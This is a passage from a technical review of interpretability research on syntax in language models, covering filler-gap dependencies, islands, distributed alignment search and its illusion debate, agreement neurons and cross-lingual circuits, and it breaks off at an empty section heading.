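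A weak interaction inside an island could also mean that the model loses track of everything in a complicated sentence. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) ruled this out by showing that the models carried some expectations about gender into islands. The models therefore seem to have learned something specific about gaps.

The combined measure can still mislead. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested the smaller LSTM on clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today". By the combined measure, the network had learned that islands block gaps in clefts. But among the island sentences without a gap, it assigned higher surprisal to the grammatical version than to the ungrammatical one. Its good results on sentences with gaps had hidden this failure, so results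 for sentences with and without gaps should be reported separately.

### Exchanging a single direction

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies a hidden state from the model's run on one sentence (the source) into its run on another (the base). If the source contains *what* and the base contains *that*, copying the state after *devoured* should make the model predict a gap. If it does, the information about the gap is somewhere in that state, but the result doesn't show which part of the state carries it.

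A narrower version exchanges only the part of the state along one direction $\mathbf{a}$, a vector of length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{a}\,\big(\mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)\big)$$

Suppose the base state $\mathbf{h}_b$ is (1, 0), the source state $\mathbf{h}_s$ is (2, 3) and $\mathbf{a}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the states is (1, 3), and its component along $\mathbf{a}$ is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. Adding 3 times $\mathbf{a}$ to the base gives (2.8, 2.4). The new state matches the source along $\mathbf{a}$ and the base at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$. The size of the change comes from a real sentence, whereas in AlterRep the experimenters chose it.

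Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the model's output. It starts with a random $\mathbf{a}$ and adjusts it, with the model's own weights fixed, to make the source's next word as probable as possible after the exchange:

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}}\; -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_{\mathbf{a}}(y_s \mid b, s)$$

Here $y_s$ is the word that should follow the source sentence, and $P_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the model's probability after the exchange. A probe, by contrast, learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart without access to the model's output.

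### Probes against learned directions

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared these approaches on 29 English tasks, covering agreement, filler-gap dependencies and other phenomena. Each item pairs two grammatical openings that need different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (*is*) and "The authors near the senators" (*are*). They tested nine Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order.

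For each layer and each position in the sentence, Arora and colleagues learned a direction from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. They measured how far the exchange shifted the log odds from the base's next word towards the source's, then took the best position's score in each layer and averaged these scores across layers. As a control, they replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, so that *dog* had to follow one kind of sentence and *give* the other, a pattern that no grammatical mechanism should produce. The second measure below subtracts the effect on these arbitrary words. This control is adapted from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

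| Pythia size | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: difference of averages | After control: DAS | After control: probe | After control: difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

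Random directions had an effect of at most 0.05, so probe directions do far more than disturb the model. This supports the view that probes find information the model uses. DAS had about three times the effect of a probe in the larger models, but most of that advantage disappeared with the control, and at 6.9 billion weights DAS did worse than both alternatives.

The probes' lead is less secure than it appears in the table. Their scores are higher after the subtraction than their raw effects, which is possible only if some edits shifted the arbitrary words in the wrong direction. With different arbitrary words, the subtraction might not have raised their scores.

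### How the mechanisms develop in training

Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to copies of the billion-parameter Pythia saved at different points in training. One task involved *any*, a negative polarity item (a word that requires a context such as negation). *Any* can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but *some* must be used instead after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed".

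After 1,000 training steps, the important states were at the opening word and the main verb. The state at the auxiliary *has* became important by step 2,000, and the state at *that* by step 3,000. In the finished model, information about negation passes from the opening word to *that* in the early layers, then to *has*, and reaches the main verb in the later layers. The mechanism for a filler-gap task developed more slowly. At step 2,000, the important states were at the filler, the word *the* just after it and the last word before the gap. The main verb of the clause became important only after step 10,000.

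Arora and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms appear in distinct stages. Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) patched whole states in the same model and found that effects for filler-gap sentences increased steadily during training. The two findings are compatible, since new positions can join a mechanism while its overall effect gradually grows. It is also hard to tell a sudden change from a fast but gradual one with only a few saved copies of the model from training.

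DAS had some effect even before training, when the model's weights were random and encoded no grammar. A positive DAS result without a control is therefore weak evidence.

### Can the intervention create the effect?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how an exchange can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. Their example is a network with three units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

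$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output, but its value is always 0. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, with the source state's component changes the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. But unit 3 has not changed. The output changed because the edit switched on unit 2, using the difference between the two inputs in unit 1.

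This can happen in real transformers. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has a block of 3,072 units. The layer compresses their activity into 768 numbers, which it adds to the hidden state, so at least 2,304 independent directions in that activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search one of these blocks while GPT-2 completed passages such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is *Mary*, and the exchange was meant to make the model prefer *John*.

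| What they exchanged | Fall in the preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All units in the block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole hidden state after the layer | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in that hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

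A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Exchanging everything in the block did not weaken the preference for the right name, but exchanging one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Removing the part of that direction with no connection to the output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks, so Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method in general.

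Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) contains only unit 3, which is responsible for the output. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies unit 3 as an illusion.

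This calculation depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but the output is then 5 and unit 3 passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part, once rescaled, is the same vector. If neither vector is rescaled, both directions fail. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the broader objection still holds even though the example does not work as described.

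Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's block changed at most 4.2 per cent of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half still matters, because several parts of the model may contribute to one answer. Both teams agree that such directions are probably common, but disagree about whether to call them illusions or facts about how networks represent information.

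For the study of syntax, it matters more whether the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Most of the experiments described here edit the hidden state after a whole layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely. But the controls in *CausalGym* also edited these states, and DAS could still make the models produce *dog* and *give*. Comparing the effect of editing a learned direction with that of swapping the whole state is an additional check that takes little extra work.

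Testing whether a network carries out some algorithm requires a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, and this raises a more general problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. As in Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about probes, a positive result is uninformative when the method is unrestricted.

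These studies restrict DAS to a single straight direction, so the theorem does not make their results meaningless. But their conclusions depend on the assumption that models encode grammatical properties as single directions. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow without that assumption. Tests on new sentences and constructions help, because there is no particular reason to expect a map that merely fits its training examples to work on them.

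### Do different constructions share a mechanism?

Many theories of grammar treat questions, relative clauses and clefts as different uses of one filler-gap dependency. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia does the same. They used seven constructions, including these five:

| Construction | With a gap, and the next word | Without a gap, and the next word |
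|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

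They trained DAS on six constructions and tested the resulting direction on the seventh. If the direction represents the presence of a filler, it should make the model expect a gap in the seventh construction too. In single-clause sentences, the effect was larger at every position than in two controls, one using subject-verb agreement and the other using verbs with and without objects. The second control had the same next words as some of the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that only favoured a full stop should have worked there as well. The main results are for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and two larger versions behaved similarly.

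Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, as from *who* to *what*, even within the same construction. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at the first verb of a longer sentence and regained some of it only near the gap. A rule of grammar that applied to all fillers alike would not predict either result.

Howitt and colleagues had reached a much more negative conclusion, that the smaller English LSTM learns each filler-gap construction separately. They retrained it on its original text plus 864 sentences, half of them clefts and half similar sentences without a gap. If the network treated all filler-gap dependencies alike, training on clefts should have helped it with the others. It did not help with topicalization, as in "These snacks, Mary bought today". The network also became worse at recognising islands in sentences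 related to "These snacks are tough to buy here".

The experiment had little chance of detecting transfer. The added sentences made up only about one in 3,500, and the network could already handle simple gaps in three of the four constructions before they were added, so only topicalization had much room to improve. In a second experiment, 864 topicalization sentences were not enough to teach the network even topicalization. It learned to expect a filler before a gap but did not learn that a filler rules out an ordinary object. The harm to islands is better evidence against a shared rule than the lack of transfer is, since learning more about one construction should not make the network worse at another that obeys the same rule.

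Howitt and colleagues asked whether evidence about one construction changes what an LSTM learns about others, while Boguraev and colleagues asked whether a trained transformer processes different constructions in the same way. The two studies do not directly conflict, because a model could learn the constructions at different times and still process them with the same mechanisms.

Kumon and Yanaka found signs of this. Transformers divide self-attention into several heads, and each head calculates its own weighted average of earlier words. By patching heads one at a time in the billion-weight Pythia model, they found that the same three heads, in the middle layers, carried information from filler to verb in all seven constructions. The effect had nearly reached its final size by training step 4,000 for embedded questions, but was still below it at step 10,000 for the much rarer pseudo-clefts.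 Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also had a few heads that contributed to all the constructions.

Negative polarity items showed no such common pattern. The important heads and layers varied between sentences with *no*, conditionals, superlatives and other contexts that allow *any*. This contrast makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because it shows that the method does not always find a shared mechanism.

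Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the three heads' activity by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy increased with the factor in most filler-gap categories where it could still rise. BLiMP includes kinds of gap that they had not used to find the heads. Agreement across attractors also improved, so the heads probably handle links between distant words more generally. Questions, relative clauses and clefts may therefore share these heads without sharing a representation specific to fillers.

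### Do the learned directions generalise?

The findings on DAS conflict more sharply. Boguraev and colleagues found that its directions transfer between constructions. Kumon and Yanaka also trained DAS on all but one construction and tested it on the remaining one, but with two sets of test sentences. The first set shared its vocabulary with the training sentences. DAS lost much of its effect on the second, which used a separate vocabulary and a different template. Patching gave similar results on both sets.

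That comparison favours patching, which takes a new state from the source sentence each time and so has no learned component that could fail to generalise. Its stable results show that the same heads and layers matter across vocabularies, but not that the information always has the same form inside them. The failure of DAS still counts against the strongest reading of the 2025 results. The constructions there had similar templates and often the same next words, so some of the transfer may have come from the vocabulary rather than from a general representation of fillers. The weaker transfer between *who* and *what* also suggests this.

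Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, addressed this concern by learning directions in one language and testing them in others, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights. Filler-gap directions had clearly larger effects in other languages than in the controls, and transferred better between languages with similar grammar. Words alone are unlikely to explain this, but the same full stop marks a gap in their English, Italian and Bulgarian examples, so they added a test in which the next words were new. Transfer was still mostly above the controls.

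These studies support a shared route from filler to gap more strongly than a single shared direction. Patching, strengthening the heads and results on sentences with new vocabulary all provide evidence for the route. The evidence for a single direction depends on a method that can also fit arbitrary words, and on templates with limited variety. Training DAS on much more varied sentences would help show whether it failed on new vocabulary because its training data were too narrow or because the models have no single direction for fillers.

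### Islands that block by degrees

Joining two verb phrases with *and* usually creates an island. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, because *what* belongs to only one of the two joined phrases. But most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw". How acceptable such sentences are varies gradually with their words, so a model that learned only "no gaps after *and*" would not match human judgements.

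Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared 25 models, with 70 million to 9 billion weights, against ratings that other researchers had collected from 442 people. Across 33 pairs of verb phrases, the correlation between the average rating and a model's licensing interaction ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models had therefore learned much of the variation between these sentences, not just the general restriction.

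To study the cause, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS in three small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2 families. They learned filler-gap directions from ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the sentences with *and*. The directions had larger effects in sentences where the model licensed a gap more strongly. They conclude that the models use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism in all these sentences, but that islands block it to different degrees.

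The success on acceptable sentences is good evidence that they involve the ordinary mechanism. The weak effect in islands is less informative, because if a model hardly distinguishes *what* from *that* by the end of "she drank whiskey and played", the source and base sentences lead to nearly the same prediction, and even a perfect exchange would barely change it. Dividing each effect by the effect of exchanging the whole state would show whether the learned direction misses anything in islands.

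A second experiment tested the blocking more directly. Boguraev and Mahowald chose eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable pairs of verb phrases. They learned directions that made the model treat an unacceptable sentence, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", like "I saw what she looked down and saw". These directions also worked on pairs held out of training. The positions of all 33 pairs along each direction correlated with the models' licensing interactions, including for the intermediate cases.

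It is less clear what the directions represent. In GPT-2, Boguraev and Mahowald took one direction from the state at *and* and looked for similar states in 100,000 short passages from books. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable sentences, and phrases such as "meat and bread" fell near the islands. The word *to* also fell on the acceptable side when it expressed a purpose, while *or* and *nor* fell on the island side. They suggest that GPT-2 distinguishes an *and* that links parts of one event from an *and* that adds items to a list. Linguists have proposed similar distinctions to explain why people accept some of these gaps.

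The direction may track the first verb phrase rather than the meaning of *and*, a simpler explanation that Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge. The first verb more often lacked an object in acceptable sentences, as with *looked*, and had one in unacceptable sentences, as with *baked*. A classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 training pairs correctly. Sentences such as "I know what she took the bus and bought" could distinguish the two explanations, because the first verb has an object but the two actions still form one event.

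## Agreement neurons in transformers

The filler-gap studies mostly learned a direction in the hidden states before editing along it. Many studies of agreement in transformers instead change individual neurons (single numbers in a hidden state) directly and measure the effect on the verb. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, adapted this approach from research on gender bias. They did not use probes because a probe may learn the task itself and provides only correlational evidence. This avoids the risk of being misled by a trained classifier, but it leaves no independent evidence of what a neuron encodes.

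### Total and indirect effects

The method is called causal mediation analysis. In medicine, it can separate the routes by which a treatment affects a patient. Here the treatment is a change in the subject's grammatical number, the outcome is the model's preference between two verb forms, and each neuron is a possible mediator, a step on the route from treatment to outcome.

Let $u$ be a prompt and $u'$ the same prompt with the subject's number swapped. The analysis starts from a ratio of probabilities:

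$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form for } u \mid u)}{P(\text{right form for } u \mid u)}$$

After the swap, $y(u')$ keeps the same two verb forms in the same places, so a model that handles agreement has a small $y(u)$ and a large $y(u')$. The total effect (TE) of the swap and the natural indirect effect (NIE) through a neuron $z$ are

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(u')}{y(u)} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE}_z = \frac{y(u;\, z = z(u'))}{y(u)} - 1$$

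Measuring the indirect effect means keeping the prompt unchanged and setting only $z$ to the value it would have had in $u'$, which is activation patching on a single neuron. Both effects are then averaged over many prompts and verbs.

Suppose a model gives *is* a probability of 0.08 and *are* a probability of 0.02 after "The key to the cabinets", so the ratio $y(u)$ is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. After "The keys to the cabinets", the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.1, so $y(u')$ is 0.1/0.005 = 20. Changing the prompt multiplies the ratio by 80, so the total effect is 20/0.25 − 1 = 79. The experimenter then returns to the singular prompt and gives one neuron its value from the plural prompt. If the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.03, the ratio doubles to 0.5, and the indirect effect is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1.

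The total effect measures how strongly a model responds to the subject's number, not how accurate it is. A model that favours the right verb form by 200 to 1 after plural subjects but the wrong form by 2 to 1 after singular ones has a total effect of 99, even though it gets every singular sentence wrong.

### Two patterns in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They generated 300 prompts for each of six constructions and measured the indirect effect of every neuron, then averaged the effects of the strongest 5 per cent of neurons in each layer.

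| Construction | Example | Layers with the largest effects in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | Effects rise towards the top layers |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Effects rise towards the top layers |
| After one adverb | The kids gently admire | Layer 0 and the upper-middle layers |
| After two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Layer 0 and the upper-middle layers |
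| After a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Layer 0 and the upper-middle layers |
| After a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Layer 0 and the upper-middle layers |

The pattern depends on whether any words come between the subject and the verb. Even a single adverb produces the second pattern, in which the effect falls to zero in the top layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, much as the LSTM had short-range and long-range number units. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only the second. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that learning from many different word orders prevented XLNet from developing separate mechanisms.

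At least part of this has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the state of the last word it has read. In "The athlete", that word is the subject, so even a change in the top layer can affect the verb directly. In "The kids gently", information about number has to move from *kids* to *gently* first, so a change to *kids* in the top layer comes too late. If the edits applied only at the subject, one mechanism could produce both patterns. That would also explain why the effect in the second pattern is large at layer 0 and absent at the top. XLNet predicts each word from a separate position, so it should show only the second pattern, and it does.

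The total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Phrases with an attractor reduced them, but adverbs increased them, apparently because an adverb signals that a verb is coming and raises the probability of the right form more than that of the wrong one. GPT-2 Medium, the size examined most closely, favoured the right verb more strongly after plural subjects than singular ones in every construction.

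Larger models did not consistently have larger total effects. The two smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, had the largest effects after adverbs. Earlier work had found that larger models choose the right verb more often, so the margin between the two verb forms need not grow with accuracy. The average total effect is also sensitive to extreme values. A model with a total effect of 10,000 on one prompt and 0 on nine others averages 1,000, twice the average of a model with an effect of 500 on all ten. A larger model could therefore be more reliable and still have a lower average.

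Individual neurons had weaker effects in larger models, and the important ones were spread over more layers. This is a problem for a method that changes one neuron at a time, because redundant neurons can make each one's effect look small.

### Which neurons languages share

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) extended the method to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. The study covers XGLM, which is a left-to-right multilingual model, as well as multilingual BERT and a BERT-type model for each language.

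Mueller and colleagues again found different patterns for adjacent and separated subjects, including in the BERT-type models. Word position does not explain the difference in those models, because a masked verb has its own position even when the subject is right next to it. Some difference between short-range and long-range agreement therefore seems real. They leave open whether the models have two mechanisms or one mechanism whose results they use in two ways.

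To find shared neurons, the study compared the 30 with the largest indirect effects for each construction and language. Within English, constructions shared many of these neurons. Almost none of them mattered for predicting common word pairs, such as *police officer*, or plausible descriptions, such as *red apple*, so the neurons do not simply track which words go together.

Pairs of languages shared far fewer agreement neurons than pairs of constructions within one language. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was above chance for every pair of constructions, and was no greater when the two constructions were the same. The shared neurons may therefore serve agreement in general. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant, even though the model used similar layers across languages. Similar layer patterns therefore do not imply that the same neurons are involved.

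Mueller and colleagues also changed increasingly large sets of neurons, starting with those that had the largest effects. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero in simple sentences, but some sets had an effect of about 340. They conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the model's sensitivity to syntax, because other neurons offset the ones that favour the right verb.

This would be the pattern in which a model uses number but another influence outweighs it. But the figure of 340 exaggerates the case. The full set of neurons is one of the sets compared, so the maximum cannot be lower than the total effect. The best sets also mix some neurons' values from a singular prompt with others' from a plural one, a combination that may never occur when the model reads real text. The result shows that contributions cancel out, but not that multilingual BERT has a hidden ability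 of that size.

### Units for 67 phenomena

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covered far more grammar, using all 67 groups of minimal pairs in BLiMP. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, using a method from neuroscience in which researchers compare brain responses to faces and to other objects to find the areas that respond to faces.

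For each unit, again one number in a hidden state, they recorded the absolute activity $|a|$ at the last word of every sentence. They compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\overline{|a|}_{+} - \overline{|a|}_{-}}{\sqrt{s_{+}^2/n_{+} + s_{-}^2/n_{-}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two averages, and the denominator is the standard error of that difference, calculated from the variances $s^2$ and the numbers of sentences $n$. For each phenomenon, they kept the 1 per cent of units with the highest values.

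The selection was stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each group of 1,000 pairs in half, the units selected from each half overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. As a control, they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", and the overlap was 1.03 per cent, about chance level.

They then used one half of the pairs to select units, set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

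| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero 0.5% of units | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Zero 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Zero 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Set 1% to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Two models, Gemma 3 (20.9 points) and Mistral (12.7), account for much of the average loss at 1 per cent. DeepSeek lost only 0.8 points, and the other four lost between 3.9 and 5.5. The last row is a weaker check than it appears, because every unit received the same value, the average over all units in all layers. In most of the models that value is practically zero, so the test is nearly the same as the earlier one.

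Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had criticised an earlier study that used this kind of selection and ablation. Some units are up to 20 times as active as others in their layer, and comparing activity tends to pick them out. Zeroing such units can disrupt a model whatever they encode. The control with random labels largely deals with the first problem, since units selected only for their high activity would have turned up in both halves, but it does not deal with the second. A further control, zeroing the units for one phenomenon and testing the model on another, would show whether the damage is specific.

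The main result is the overlap between types of agreement, which the table gives as the average percentage of selected units that two phenomena share. The overlap expected by chance is 1 per cent.

| Type of agreement | Same type | Other agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun (*these cats*) | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb (*the cats sleep*) | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
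| Pronoun and antecedent (*the girl saw herself*) | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Within most other BLiMP categories, the units selected for different phenomena overlapped much less, and no unit was selected for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models.

One of their controls weakens this conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with an unrelated word, which changed the meaning without breaking a rule. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent, not far below the 15 to 23 per cent between types of agreement and above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. So some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

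The evidence that the pattern holds in other languages is also uneven. In Russian, tested only with Gemma 3, types of agreement overlapped with each other by 22 to 26 per cent and with other phenomena by 16 to 19 per cent. In Chinese, the overlap between types was only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. The lowest figure was for classifiers, words that accompany a number and must suit the noun's meaning, so this type of agreement may have little in common with the others.

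For the widest comparison, they selected units for subject-verb number agreement in many languages, again in Gemma 3. Among the 57 languages for which they had complete grammatical descriptions (1,586 usable pairs), pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units (rank correlation 0.46). Across a larger set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72 per cent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Serbo-Croatian and Czech also share many words, as related languages do, so the correlation doesn't separate similar grammar from similar vocabulary.

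### Why overlap is not enough

The selected units may not encode number. A unit that is active whenever the subject is plural would be active for the grammatical "the boys greet" and the ungrammatical "the boys greets", but not for "the boy greets" or "the boy greet". Its average activation would be the same for grammatical and ungrammatical strings, so the t-test would not select it. The test favours units that respond differently once a violation has occurred, whereas Finlayson and colleagues looked for neurons that encode the subject's number before the verb appears. The two studies may therefore have found entirely different units, although both describe them as units for agreement.

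Overlap is also weak evidence of whether two tasks use the shared parts in the same way. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks, including subject-verb agreement and choosing *he* or *she* to match a noun, in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. A circuit is a small set of connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on a task when the rest of the model receives altered input. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about linguistic form and 0.11 between a task about form and a task such as recalling capitals.

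By this measure, there was hardly any common system for grammar. Yet circuits for linguistic form performed better on other tasks of that kind than on reasoning or factual tasks. Conversely, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which compared methods for finding a subject-verb agreement circuit, reports that one circuit overlapped heavily with the circuit found by patching but performed much worse.

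The claim that a model encodes agreement has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the model uses one representation of number for verbs, determiners and pronouns. A probe trained on subject-verb sentences should then also identify number in sentences with *herself* or *themselves*, and a single edit from singular to plural should change all three kinds of word. In the stronger version, the model represents whether words match, whatever the feature. A probe trained to detect number mismatches should then also detect gender mismatches, and editing that signal should change the model's preference in both cases. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test either version. They describe their analyses as mainly correlational and say that the causal importance of the shared units remains to be tested.

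### A direction from English, applied to Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, edit grammatical number, though only for verbs. They studied Gemma 2B with English sentences like those in *CausalGym*, where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, and built similar sentences in Spanish. Using patching, they found that the same attention head in layer 13 was the most important in both languages. Finlayson and colleagues had found no consistent role for attention heads in GPT-2.

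The head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer responds to this signal. A positive activation raises the probability of plural forms such as *are*, and a negative activation raises the probability of singular forms such as *is*. The mechanism is not entirely shared across languages, since some later neurons promote only verb forms from languages other than English.

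They found the direction $\mathbf{d}$ in English sentences, then added it to or subtracted it from the head's output $\mathbf{a}$ at the last word of Spanish ones:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} \pm \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Adding it made the model favour plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. In one example, the edit replaced *era* ("was") and *es* ("is") among the most likely next words with *eran* ("were") and *son* ("are"), and left most of the other words in place. General damage to the model would not produce such a specific change.

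The behaviour, the readable direction and the edit all concern the same head and the same sentences, so together they support a shared representation of subject number much more strongly than overlap alone would. The evidence covers only two languages, which have similar agreement. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit using the English direction reversed the model's preference in Spanish sentences with plural subjects but only weakened it in those with singular subjects.

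Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for shared attention heads in 29 languages and five model families. They prompted the models directly for conjugations, using "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense" followed by a pronoun. They patched each head in turn and compared the resulting maps of effects. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had maps more similar to each other than to those of languages whose verbs don't. English became more like the first group when the prompts involved the third person singular, its only distinct present-tense form.

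The English result is a good comparison because the language stays the same. But when the verb form does not change, patching has little to restore, so the map may be mostly noise. Noise alone would lower the correlations, even if the heads had the same function. Gidi and colleagues also caution that the heads may differ in ordinary sentences.

Only Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, combined trained probes with edits. They trained probes for number, gender, tense and other properties in up to 23 languages, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected each probe. Up to half of these features were shared across languages. Removing the shared features from Llama lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, which shows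 that the probes relied on them but doesn't show whether the model did.

In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues intervened on the model itself, fixing one shared feature at a chosen value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Judged by the probes, this often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and rarely changed the other properties. Some edits failed or produced nonsense, and the values often had to be far higher than any that occur naturally. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text.

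These edits concern number more than agreement. If a translation changes from "the parents were" to "the parent was", the meaning has changed but the verb still matches its subject. To test agreement, the edit would have to leave *the parents* in place and change only the verb, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's did. Applying their direction to sentences that need *this* or *these*, or *herself* or *themselves*, would show whether the model uses it for more than one kind of agreement.

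## Probes and challenge sets compared across many models

Most of the studies of agreement neurons changed a model's states without training a probe. Much more often, researchers test a model's output and probe its states but change nothing inside it. Only 19 per cent of the 337 articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions.

Of the 147 studies in the review that used probes, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate hardly varied between phenomena. Behavioural scores varied much more. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement but below 75 per cent on six other categories, including island effects and negative polarity items. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not show how good a representation is or whether the model uses it.

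The comparison is rough because they had accuracy scores for behaviour but sorted the probing studies only into successes, failures and mixed results. A probe with 70 per cent accuracy and one with 99 per cent could both count as successes, which would hide differences between phenomena. They also warn of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. If 65 per cent of all probing studies succeeded, and successful ones were three times as likely to be published, 85 per cent of the published studies would be successful.

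### Thirty-two models and three syntax probes

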